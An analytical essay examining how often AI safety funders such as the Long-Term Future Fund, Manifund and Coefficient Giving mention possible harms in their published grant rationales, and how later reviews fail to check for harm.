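Most published rationales do not mention any harm the grant might do, even as a caveat. Long-Term Future Fund managers explained 45 grants in the April 2019 report and the two later payout reports, and mentioned no possible harm for 28 of the grants (62%). Manifund's regrantors and Coefficient Giving seem to mention harm even less often, although they also publish much less about each grant.

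### Counting the write-ups

The table counts each text once, under its most definite statement about harm.

| Texts | Number | Quantified | Named | Caveat | Absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2019 round | 23 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 15 |
| January 2022 to April 2023 | 15 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 10 |
| May 2023 to March 2024 | 7 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| All Long-Term Future Fund entries | 45 | 1 | 9 | 7 | 28 |
| Manifund, largest projects of the 2025 cycle | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8 |
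| Coefficient Giving, 2025 and 2026 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 |

The only number given for a downside risk is Caleb Parikh's discount for the Conjecture workshop. Only the entry on steering language models lists faster AI progress caused by the grant itself as a possible harm. Most of the other named harms are damage to the field or its communities. For example, Oliver Habryka supported a $22,000 grant to Skyler Crossman for meetups of readers of the blog Astral Codex Ten. He worried that paying organisers to find recruits for a funder's priorities gives them a reason to deceive members who only came to meet people and talk about interesting things, and that healthy local groups might then never form. He hadn't resolved this worry, but went ahead because the grant was small.

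Three of the nine named harms are debatable, and a stricter reader would count only six. Habryka's worries about giving the Machine Intelligence Research Institute too much money apply to a far larger grant than the one he recommended. In his 2023 entry on Alex Turner, he regrets that people overinterpreted Turner's results, but that had already happened. The strain discussed in the entry on Gabriel Mukobi comes from independent research, which Mukobi wasn't going to do.

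Whether an entry mentions harm seems to depend at least as much on who wrote it as on the grant. Nine managers wrote the 45 entries, and three of them, Habryka, Linchuan Zhang and Parikh, wrote all 17 that mention harm. The other six wrote 14 entries, including ones for a biosecurity summit and three interpretability research grants, so they probably did not handle only harmless projects.

Entries on larger grants didn't discuss harm more either. In each of the three reports, the entry on the largest written-up grant mentions no harms. These grants were $150,000 to the Center for Applied Rationality, $316,000 to the training programme MATS and $121,575 to the video-maker Robert Miles. Some of these omissions are surely appropriate. For example, Asya Bergal had little to warn donors about when she recommended $23,544 for twelve more episodes of a podcast in which Daniel Filan interviews alignment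 researchers.

The zero for Manifund is weak evidence. Manifund's *Where regrantors give* ranks projects by how much regrantors gave them in the cycle that began in the second quarter of 2025. The top ten received about $1.2 million. The page shows 19 comments for eight of them, mostly only the opening lines, and none for the other two. People tend to praise first and raise reservations later. For instance, Gavin Leech's comment on a $97,000 regrant for a feature film about people gradually losing power to AI begins with the film-makers' talent and low costs. The rest of his comment may discuss how a bad film could affect public opinion.

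Coefficient Giving's texts are complete but very short. Its 2026 post on expanding its AI work describes four AI grants in one to three sentences each: $160 million to Resolution, more than $70 million over two years to Redwood Research, and smaller sums to Epoch AI and Jacob Tsimerman's institute. The fifth text in the table covers a 2025 grant of roughly $1 million for the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator (ARENA), a training programme. Longterm Wiki's *Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator* reproduces the funder's paragraph on this grant, which states the amount and purpose and mentions an earlier grant.

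### The Resolution grant

Coefficient Giving explains the grant to Resolution in a single sentence of its post. The grant is more than five times the size of Open Philanthropy's 2017 grant to OpenAI, which got its own long page.

Most of the details come from the grantee. Resolution announced that $108 million is a base grant and that the other $52 million depends on how well hiring goes and how much computing power it needs. The base grant includes a small budget for regranting to other alignment researchers and to shared infrastructure. Six weeks passed between the first conversation and the confirmation of the grant. Pirate Wires (2026) reported in July that Resolution had existed only since June, and that the grant was about four times what Elon Musk gave OpenAI when OpenAI launched as a nonprofit.

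The conditions protect Coefficient Giving from paying for staff and computers that Resolution can't use, but they would not hold back any funding if the research turned out to help companies build more powerful AI. That risk is reasonable to ask about because Resolution wants to automate part of alignment research, in both theory and experiments. Methods for getting AI systems to do good research on one subject may well carry over to others, including making AI more capable.

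Resolution could give a good answer. It argues that developers already work with tighter feedback loops and far more resources, so a nonprofit's methods might add little to theirs. It also promises, in a parenthesis, to do no large training runs, but doesn't say why. The reason could be safety or simply cost. Coefficient Giving may have raised all this with Irving during those six weeks, but neither organisation's announcement discusses it.

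### Harms that hardly anyone mentions

Grants can draw people away from other useful work. Resolution writes that its pay is well above what nonprofits and universities normally offer, though it won't match the equity at leading AI companies. Coefficient Giving encourages its strongest grantees to consider higher salaries so that they can compete for talent. A researcher who leaves an AI company for Resolution may do more good there, but when a researcher leaves a small safety group, the field gains only if the new work is better by more than the old group loses. Resolution expects great research to continue in universities and smaller nonprofits, but doesn't mention that it will be hiring from the same pool.

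The Long-Term Future Fund's managers mostly treated drawing people away from other work or study as a benefit or as a question about the grantee's alternatives. One of Zhang's two main reasons for funding the forecasting platform Manifold Markets was to move three very good engineers into work that effective altruists value. When Joseph Bloom applied for $50,000 to study how a type of AI model makes decisions, Thomas Larsen encouraged him to apply for jobs at safety organisations as well, because he thought people generally got more done there than on their own. He supported the grant partly because those jobs were so competitive. Larsen considered carefully what Bloom would otherwise do, but as a matter of opportunity cost. Jacob L., who received $27,000 for a forecasting platform, told the fund that he had dropped out of a master's degree to work on it full time, and Habryka's entry quotes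 this without comment.

The rationales also almost never discuss the risk of depending on a single funder. The exception is Matt Wage's 2019 entry on Ought, a nonprofit that tries to put ideas from alignment research into practice. The $50,000 grant was partly meant to help Ought diversify its funding, because almost all its money came from two sources, but Wage didn't explain what could go wrong. A group with one main funder may hesitate to criticise that funder or to pursue research it dislikes, and it can collapse if the funder changes course. The Long-Term Future Fund took this risk seriously in its own case. Zhang and colleagues wrote that it had distanced itself from Open Philanthropy since August 2023, partly to make funders and grantees more independent.

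Coefficient Giving will be Resolution's only funder at first, though Resolution hopes to raise larger sums from a mixture of sources later. Other large grantees may be nearly as dependent. According to *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026), several funders committed over $30 million in 2025 to FAR.AI, a research group that also administered the Long-Term Future Fund's steering grant. But Longterm Wiki (2026) lists a single grant of $28,675,000 to FAR.AI from Coefficient Giving in September 2025. If both figures are right and cover the same commitments, Coefficient Giving supplied up to 96% of the money.

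Grantees that depend on the same donors can also all get into trouble at once. Stan calls the link between AI companies' valuations and the money for independent scrutiny of them "the correlation nobody has priced". Coefficient Giving wants organisations to grow now so that they can use an expected increase in philanthropic money well, but admits that nobody knows how much will arrive or when. If it doesn't come, groups that have hired quickly at higher salaries will have to shrink, a possibility the post doesn't discuss.

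The managers also say little about trainees who go on to work for AI developers. The funder describes the purpose of ARENA's training as "contributing directly to AI alignment in technical roles", but doesn't discuss where graduates end up. Parikh mentions that many MATS fellows went on to receive grants or kept working with their mentors. In the entry on Logan Smith, Zhang believed that Anthropic had later hired some independent researchers the fund had paid to work on sparse autoencoders, a technique for breaking a model's internal activity into parts that people can interpret. Zhang mentions this while explaining how valuable the research was.

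Many people in the field would count those hires as a success, since Anthropic does a lot of interpretability research. Others would point out that Anthropic also builds some of the most powerful models, and that a charity had paid to prepare its recruits. Habryka came closest to discussing this harm in 2019, when he wrote that Orpheus Lummis might drift into capabilities research without a grant, but that grant was supposed to prevent the harm. Because the field disagrees about whether such jobs do harm, donors would find it useful to know a funder's view on them.

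### Grants that funders refused

The clearest reason some harms do not appear is that funders rarely explain refusals, so the published grants look safer than the applications did. Zhang and colleagues link to a post by Zhang about adverse selection, which describes some refusals. Once well-informed funders have picked out the good projects, those still looking for money include many that someone rejected for a good reason. A new donor who judges them only by their applications will tend to fund the wrong ones.

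Zhang gave nine examples, with details changed or several cases merged to protect the applicants. Four bear on harm:

- One application was full of impressive terms, but Zhang and colleagues could not see how the work differed from ordinary research on AI capabilities.
- Another funder warned of serious doubts about a project leader's professional competence, in a field where mistakes could be costly.
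- Zhang investigated rumours about an applicant and found too many warning signs about their integrity. Examples of such signs include faked data, plagiarism and harm to colleagues.
- Zhang had minor concerns about an applicant's history, but another funder paid before Zhang could look into them.

So harm does decide some applications. This list doesn't show how many, because Zhang chose the examples partly for their relevance to downside risks. Zhang wrote that the usual reason for a refusal was that the expected results did not justify the cost.

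Many of the refused projects later found money from other funders or private donors. One funder's serious concern can therefore be missing from the public record while another funder lists the same project with a favourable description. Zhang did not publish refusals because some of the information was confidential, a public rejection could be cruel to people with little power, and other funders might copy a subjective judgement. The fear of being named might also put off good applicants. The fourth example supports this caution, since Zhang later became reasonably sure that none of the concerns had come true.

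How much this matters depends on how bad the worst projects are. In reply to the post, a member of Manifund's team compared two hypothetical sets of 100 projects. In the first, one project does 1,000 units of good, four do 100 units of harm each and the rest do nothing. Funding them all does 600 units of net good (1,000 − 400), so a funder who isn't sure which project is the great one should be generous. In the second, two projects do 1,000 units of good each and three do 1,000 units of harm each. Funding them all does 1,000 units of net harm, so careful screening is worthwhile. The commenter believed that reality was closer to the first set, because the best projects do much more good than the worst do harm. Another commenter objected that an investor in a start-up can lose only the investment, while a bad safety project can do much more damage than it cost.

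Manifund's regrantors evidently consider adverse selection. Neel Nanda noted in brackets that it wasn't a problem with a $60,000 regrant for a blogging fellowship, because other funders had simply overlooked the opportunity. Two of the regrantors who supported Lightcone Infrastructure cited its struggle to get money from the usual funders as a reason to give. Zhang would have wanted to know why those funders had refused. The regrantors may have known, but they don't explain it in the openings of their comments.

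#### A refusal that left a trace

Habryka once published his fears about a project the fund had not supported. The EA Hotel in Blackpool offered free lodging to people working on effective altruist projects. Habryka had sent feedback to the hotel's founder, Greg Colbourn, and with his permission posted it in the comments under the April 2019 report. He thought the hotel was more likely to do net harm than most projects he had recommended, although he didn't expect the harm to be huge.

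He described two harms in detail. He thought the hotel had been too eager for publicity, which would attract people who wanted free resources and didn't share the movement's aims. He also feared it would fill with young, dedicated and frustrated people looking for guidance, who would be easy targets for anyone seeking influence over them and might come into conflict with the wider community.

Colbourn replied that he had never sought publicity, that reporters had turned up uninvited, and that he had since refused about 20 requests. Habryka then withdrew most of the first point. Colbourn answered the second by saying that guests were about 28 on average and mostly stayed in touch with the wider movement. Habryka still thought the problems could be overcome, and expected to recommend a grant in the next round.

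One of the two harms rested largely on a mistake, and because the refusal was public, the person best placed to correct it could do so where donors would see it. Publishing the refusal required Colbourn's consent, though, and an applicant with more to hide would probably not have given it.

### Drafts, privacy and dangerous details

Even for approved grants, the funder may not be the only one deciding what the published rationale includes. Open Philanthropy's page on four early grants to Redwood Research, totalling $9.42 million, describes the organisation in one sentence and says that Redwood's staff reviewed the page before publication. Such a review probably affects the discussion of some harms more than others. A grantee can accept a remark that interpretability research might help AI companies, because it applies to the whole field, but few would accept a sentence questioning their own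 director's judgement.

Grantees don't always get the write-up they want. Parikh published his doubts about the integrity of Conjecture's chief executive, though the final version also includes an update that Conjecture suggested about a retrospective on the workshop. Zhang's entry on the prediction market consultant Solomon Sia describes where Sia disagreed. A funder can add a grantee's reply in a few lines and still keep its own view, but only if it is willing to disagree with the grantee in public.

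Rationales sometimes omit details because publishing them would be dangerous. The anonymous $17,000 grant funded an independent search for weaknesses in new biotechnology. The fund had considered paying for the whole year, but the grantee found most of the money elsewhere and asked only for the rest. Zhang thought the grant might be among the fund's three best in biosecurity that year.

The entry has only one vague sentence on downsides, but Zhang's comments about the applicant suggest more about the risk. Zhang valued the applicant's unusual mix of biosecurity knowledge and security mindset, and expected the work to be discreet, which is harder for academics who need to publish. Zhang also wrote that a lack of good connections would have been a major concern in someone analysing threats alone. Zhang never describes the danger, but these remarks suggest the likely harm is that a researcher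 discovers a weakness and tells the wrong people, or everyone.

Secrecy about dangerous information accounts for few of the gaps. In the discussion of the previous report, a fund manager wrote that only a small minority of requests for privacy were about such information, and did not want to use them as an excuse. Applicants may have other reasons. People early in their careers, for example, may not want a small grant to tie them publicly to effective altruism. The manager suggested letting donors restrict their gifts to public grants, or showing private write-ups to larger donors. Another participant replied that the restriction would achieve little unless most donors chose it, because the fund could pay for private grants with the other donors' money.

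### How readers received candour

The 2019 report explained more than any later one, and it also drew harsh comments. Several readers pleaded for restraint. One called some of the criticism uncharitable or plainly rude, and thought that having to answer it would discourage the fund's busy managers from writing more such reports. Another predicted that such threads would discourage people from becoming grantmakers, even more from publishing their reasons, and most of all from answering comments. That reader also expected grantees to refuse public discussion of their projects for fear of ridicule.

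A potential applicant disagreed, arguing that people who steer so much money need all the criticism they can get, even if some of it is in bad faith. Another reader replied that on a post with more than 100 comments, better criticism would help more than additional criticism.

Habryka was not deterred. When asked afterwards, he said he was quite happy with the reception and thought the conversations had turned out well, although he was short of time. He later wrote just as frankly about Turner and the Crossman meetups. His colleagues may have drawn a different lesson, but there is no direct evidence of this. The fund's write-ups did become rarer, but its applications were doubling at the time.

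It is also unclear whether admitting to possible harm provoked people. One reader who asked for less personal criticism reworded three typical complaints as general rules: managers shouldn't fund their friends, the fund shouldn't print books no professional had edited, and money for people recovering from burnout should come from elsewhere. All three are objections to the choice of grants, so a manager who left out every worry about harm would have received the same complaints.

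### Bollard and Grilo on longer write-ups

Open Philanthropy's staff have defended short pages for other reasons. In *Should the main text of the write-ups of Open Philanthropy’s large grants*, Vasco Grilo argued for more transparent reasoning, at least for grants of $1 million or more. He put the case to Lewis Bollard, who leads the funder's work on farm animal welfare. Bollard thought the criticism was fair but that longer pages would not be worthwhile.

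Bollard named three drawbacks of longer pages. Staff would have to write the text and agree the wording with the grantee, groups would share less confidential information if they expected it to appear online, and people would quote rough analyses out of context. As for the benefits, he believed that few people would read longer pages and that most of those readers couldn't direct much money.

Grilo's point about the size of the grants is a strong reply to the objection that writing costs too much. Suppose a thorough page takes 70 hours of work at $200 an hour, both invented figures. It would cost $14,000, about a thousandth of the average grant in his sample. The comparison is a little unfair because Coefficient Giving says its impact is limited mainly by staff time, not money, and time spent writing is time not spent investigating the next grant. Still, a paragraph on possible harm takes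 much less than 70 hours if the investigator has already thought about it, and a large grant can usually do more harm than a small one.

A larger grant doesn't reduce the other two drawbacks. Funders often learn of a danger from confidential information, as Zhang's examples show, and will make worse decisions if they lose access to it. The risk of being quoted out of context may even increase with grant size, since opponents take more interest in large grants.

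Bollard's best argument where harm is concerned is that a funder's admission that its own grant might backfire would be very useful to opponents. His team used to publish grantees' applications, and the meat industry used one from *The Guardian*, which wanted money to cover factory farming, as evidence that the newspaper was biased and motivated by money. That document was the applicant's own proposal and admitted no harm, but the case shows that opponents read such documents and would probably use a funder's doubts in the same way. An AI company could do the same to a grantee that criticized it. If this fear keeps funders from publishing doubts, readers have even less reason to assume that a rationale without them means nobody had any.

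His claim about readership is less convincing for harms. A cost-effectiveness estimate is mostly useful to people with money to give, but a warning can be useful even if it has only one reader, such as another funder about to support the same group or somebody who knows the warning is wrong. One reader, Colbourn, changed Habryka's mind. Bollard gave no figures for how many people read the pages, and Grilo gave no example of a grant that a longer page would have improved.

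Grilo also proposed an easier method, in which Open Philanthropy would publish a version of each application, as Manifund does, and let grantees remove whatever they liked. Bollard replied that his team had tried this, and that applicants had either told them less or had to write a second application for the public. Whether published applications discussed harms would depend on the form, because applicants seldom volunteer the damage they might do. Manifund asks about it, and Timaeus and Holly Elmore gave substantive answers, including risks that their supporters never mentioned. Under Grilo's proposal, they could have deleted those answers before publication, and the funder's own opinion would still be missing.

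## What later reviews say about harm

Hardly anyone has published a follow-up on whether the harms feared from an AI safety grant occurred. Reviewers have mostly looked at whether grantees delivered what they promised, which a project can do while still causing harm. The main exception is a Manifund review that marked a grant down because it might have sped up AI, though the review did not establish that it had.

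### An outside review of the early grants

Nuño Sempere's *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees* (2021) reviews the fund's November 2018 and April 2019 rounds, whose grantees had had at least two years to produce something. He searched briefly for each grantee on Google, LessWrong and the EA Forum, and seldom contacted anyone. He sorted 23 grants into five categories and left out another five, worth $195,000, because of a perceived conflict of interest.

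| Category | Grants | Money |
|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 | $178,500 |
| As successful as expected | 5 | $147,250 |
| Not as successful as hoped for | 3 | $80,000 |
| Not successful | 3 | $110,000 |
| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 |

The review's ratings have no category for harm. The reviewer told a commenter that he had judged each grant by whether it achieved the purpose in its rationale or something similarly valuable. On that test, a useless grant and a disastrous one get the same rating, and a project that met its goals while harming other people could be rated near the top. The AI Safety Camp would probably have counted as a success if it had filled up every year, even if it had shaped European research badly, as Habryka feared.

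One of the two assessments that Sempere published in full covers a grant with a specific possible harm. Habryka had worried that closer ties to effective altruism would make the Kocherga community in Moscow care less about careful thinking. Two years later, its organiser reported that the grant had kept Kocherga alive until 2020, and that it had then become financially independent and was running 8 to 12 online events a week with 100 to 120 registrations. Sempere rated the grant as successful as expected, but cautioned that a non-Russian would find it difficult to evaluate. The registration figures are decent evidence that Kocherga survived, but they can't show whether its members had become less careful thinkers.

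The six grants with very little information received 36% of the money. Sempere at first took the lack of information as a sign of failure, but then followed up on some of the grants and found work that was unpublished or hard to find. Harm would be even harder to find this way, because few grantees would post about it.

He also kept the grant-by-grant version private, though he shared it with some of the fund's managers. He thought people might find public evaluations stressful or unfair, and that a mistaken one could do disproportionate damage to its subject. These are good reasons, and they apply even more to accusations of harm, so the public might not have heard if he had found that a grant was harmful.

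One commenter wanted an extra category at the top for extreme successes, since a fund that hopes for rare successes mostly needs to know whether it got one. The reviewer agreed that he would have liked more categories. A fund worried about rare disasters needs an extra category at the bottom for the same reason.

### The fund's own follow-up

The Long-Term Future Fund's managers had little time to check on old grants. One of them expected to look closely at past results when grantees applied for more money, as many would. Reviews at that point can inform a funding decision, but they miss anyone who left the field after a bad experience. These reviews produced one published regret, when Habryka renewed Alex Turner's funding in 2023 and complained that people kept overinterpreting Turner's theorems.

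Zhang and colleagues described outcomes in three of the seven entries in their report on the period to March 2024, all concerning what the grantees produced. Gabriel Mukobi had several new publications and had been accepted to four of the six doctoral programmes he applied to, and he would graduate early enough to leave part of the grant unspent. Joshua Clymer had published his paper, which found that models trained to follow instructions on easy tasks do not naturally follow them on hard ones. The third entry compares Logan Smith's research with similar work at Anthropic. The managers had worried about harm from the steering paper, Alignment Ecosystem Development's websites and the anonymous biosecurity research, but those three entries have no paragraph on outcomes. The grants were recent, so there may have been nothing to add yet.

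The Long-Term Future Fund had promised something more systematic. In 2023 a reader asked what share of the people who received training grants were doing useful work several years later. A manager replied that the fund was carrying out retrospective evaluations, particularly of these grants, and hoped to share data in a few months. Another manager wrote that the fund was trying to have outside groups do most of this work, to reduce bias. The evaluations do not seem to have appeared. Someone commenting later on the fund's behalf said that it had commissioned some work of this kind and was unhappy with the results. The fund's closing announcement in August 2026 mentions its track record only to explain why its successor should have a new name and build its own record.

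An EA Forum commenter spent 20 minutes checking about 18 people who had received early-career grants from the fund. At least 14 were doing clearly relevant work, and the commenter couldn't tell whether the other four were. The commenter treated this as some evidence against "bycatch", which seems to mean people who are drawn to the field and then find no place in it. A reply pointed out that successful applicants are the people least likely to suffer this harm. The count also doesn't show whether training grants supply AI companies with staff, because a job at one of those companies might well count as relevant work.

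The fund's difficulty assessing harm is easier to see in a grant that failed. In July 2022 it gave $100,000 to Lone Pine Games for a video game about the stop button problem, the difficulty of building an AI system that lets people switch it off. In the discussion under *Review of past grants*, the manager who had evaluated the grant agreed that the creator seemed to have done little with it, which made it "bad in-retrospect". A critic on the forum complained that grants like this one had hurt the movement's reputation. The manager based the verdict on the missing game. The fund could notice missing work reasonably well because grantees send in progress reports every six months, but they are unlikely to report harm to others.

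EA Funds has promised that the Transformative AI Fund's quarterly reports will assess impact and that the totals will include even private grants. That would be an improvement if the assessments can record negative impact, but the launch announcement does not mention that possibility.

### Manifund's hits and misfits

Richardson's *What makes a good "regrant"?* reviews three regrants that Manifund's staff especially liked and three that seemed a poor fit for the programme. The concerns about two of the poor fits were unrelated to harm. Dan Hendrycks had given $250,000 to a publication run by his own organisation, the Center for AI Safety, which donors could have supported directly. SaferAI, a group that works on AI risk management, had received $100,000 and might be growing too fast for its inexperienced leaders.

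The third was $200,000 from Leopold Aschenbrenner to Epoch AI to pilot a new benchmark. Richardson argued that AI companies increasingly train models by rewarding correct answers, and that good reward signals are now among the scarcest things they need. A new benchmark can help supply them. The review's evidence is FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark that OpenAI commissioned from Epoch AI and had sole access to, except for a held-out set of problems. OpenAI evidently expected to gain from it, whether through faster progress or good publicity. Richardson acknowledged that many people disagree, but thought that contributing to AI capabilities makes a global catastrophe more likely and would have preferred projects with less downside risk.

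The harm is clearly named, and it lowered the reviewer's opinion of the grant. But the proposal was confidential, so Richardson did not know who would own the benchmark or whether it would speed anything up, and the review reports no attempt to find out. At the end, Austin Chen listed what the misfits had in common: they were large, they went to well-funded organisations, and each came from a single, very busy regrantor. He offered these patterns as rules of thumb for future regrants, but none of them would rule out a small grant to a new group for a benchmark that companies could train on.

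In its 2026 fundraising appeal, Manifund reviewed only its best grants, reasoning that "looking at a few successes can prove the value of our program". It calculated that its $143,000 stake in Timaeus would have grown 53-fold to $7.6 million, more than the $5.2 million it had spent on all its regranting. This calculation treats a grant as a share in a company whose value rises with later funding. A share can't be worth less than zero, so a harmful project would at worst appear as a total loss of the grant, and would appear as a gain if it kept raising money.

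The same appeal links to a spreadsheet in which an AI model ranked the best regrants in retrospect. Since Manifund's grants are public, anyone could also ask a model which ones are most likely to have done damage. The ranking would be rough, but a human reviewer could use it to choose which grants to examine.

### Open Philanthropy's forecasts

Open Philanthropy's staff could record possible harms in advance as predictions. *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?* (Prieto, 2022) describes an optional section in the internal write-up for a grant, where investigators can list predictions, each with a probability and a date. The instructions suggest that investigators look through their write-up for "expectations or worries" to turn into predictions. For example, an investigator could have written "10% chance that a company uses this research in a product by the end of 2024".

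By March 2022 Open Philanthropy staff had made 2,850 predictions and scored 743 of them as true or false. Prieto published seven examples, on matters such as whether a grantee will hire analysts on time, whether food companies will promise to stop buying eggs from caged hens, and whether Open Philanthropy will want to renew the grant. The slides for a talk that year, *How accurate are Open Phil's predictions?* (Prieto 2022), add three more, about a research institute's hires, papers and workshop. None of the ten predicts a harm. The one about renewal comes nearest, since a funder that discovered damage would presumably stop paying. But funders also stop for many other reasons, and even the renewal questions for OpenAI were not about whether it was doing harm. Some of the unpublished predictions may well be about harms.

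The results still help show how far to trust a funder who calls a harm unlikely. Predictions that staff rated at 10% or less had an average probability of 6%, but 12% of them came true. If staff were equally wrong about harms, they would have expected half as much damage as they should have. The sample is small, though it includes at least 40 scored predictions in this range, and nobody knows whether people misjudge the risk of harm in the same way as the risk of a late hire.

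The scoring method also suits milestones better than disasters. Prieto used the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the forecast and the result (1 if the event happened, 0 if not). Always answering 50% gives 0.25, and Open Philanthropy's staff got 0.217. An investigator who gave a 1% chance to something that then happened would add 0.98 to the total before averaging, whether the event was an extra hire or a catastrophe. Prieto noted in the slides that an event's probability has nothing to do with its importance.

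About half of the predictions covered two years or less, which is little time for harm that happens through the AI industry to appear. The person who recommended a grant usually also scored its predictions, partly because they were in touch with the grantee, so they would have had to record any harm done by their own grant. Prieto considered having outsiders score the predictions but worried about confidentiality and about straining relations with grantees.

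### Why indirect harms are hard to check

GiveWell, which recommends global health charities, gives a good example of how to check a past grant. It reviewed one for distributing malaria bed nets in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Local campaigns handed out nets on different dates, so researchers could compare children born at different times relative to their local campaign. They found that the campaigns cut the risk of child death by about 25%, which made the grant about as cost-effective as expected.

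It isn't possible to measure how much Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI sped up AI progress, because nobody can observe what would have happened without it. If powerful AI arrives a month early, thousands of researchers, investors and customers will have contributed, and one grant's share will be far too small to pick out. GiveWell had similar trouble reviewing $13 million of grants for advising governments, where any effect depends on what officials do.

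Even benefits can be hard to trace. In the discussion of the Lone Pine grant, the managers' critics and defenders discussed an earlier game about an AI that makes paperclips, which had more than 450,000 players in its first 11 days. One commenter knew of nobody who had gone to work on AI safety because of the game. The grant's evaluator knew several people who had discovered ideas about safety through it, and guessed that it had been worth more than $100,000. Harm can be harder to trace, because people are usually glad to say what brought them into a field, but those who tried a course or a website and left unimpressed rarely tell its funder.

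Reviewers also miss harm because they start with the grantee. They search for the grantee's name, read the grantee's reports or ask the grantee, and none of these will lead them to a person the project harmed. To find harm, a reviewer has to start with the people the project might have harmed, such as participants who never came back after a camp. That costs more, but perhaps not too much. One commenter on the Lone Pine grant suggested spending 2% of the fund's grant money on outside evaluation, which at $1 million a year would provide $60,000 for every three years of grants.

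Detecting rare harms also requires a larger sample. If each grant had a 5% chance of doing serious damage, a perfect review of 23 independent grants would still find no damage 31% of the time (0.95^23). With a 1% chance per grant, it would find none 79% of the time. Finding no damage in a review as small as the 2021 one would therefore be weak evidence that the fund was careful rather than lucky.

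### A fear that somebody could have checked

The Long-Term Future Fund's steering grant is a good one to check because Zhang and colleagues specified that the harm would come from companies using better steering to sell their models. A reviewer could investigate whether companies adopted the technique.

A year or two after the paper, a reviewer could have asked engineers at the main AI companies whether any product used activation addition and where they had learned of it. The source matters because the research was already on LessWrong when the fund paid for the paper. If no product used the technique, or if the engineers had learned of it from LessWrong, the fear about this grant would have been mostly unfounded. If a company had added it to a product after reading the paper, the fund would have had a confirmed case of the harm it described and a reason to be stricter with the next such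 application. Citation counts alone would not show whether this had happened, since academics who study safety also cite the paper.

The same payout report mentions the excitement over Golden Gate Claude, a version of Anthropic's model that researchers had steered into constantly bringing up the Golden Gate Bridge. This suggests that at least one company was interested in steering, and that its engineers would have been worth asking, although they might not have been free to answer. It isn't evidence against the grant, because it was a demonstration and used sparse autoencoders rather than contrasting prompts.
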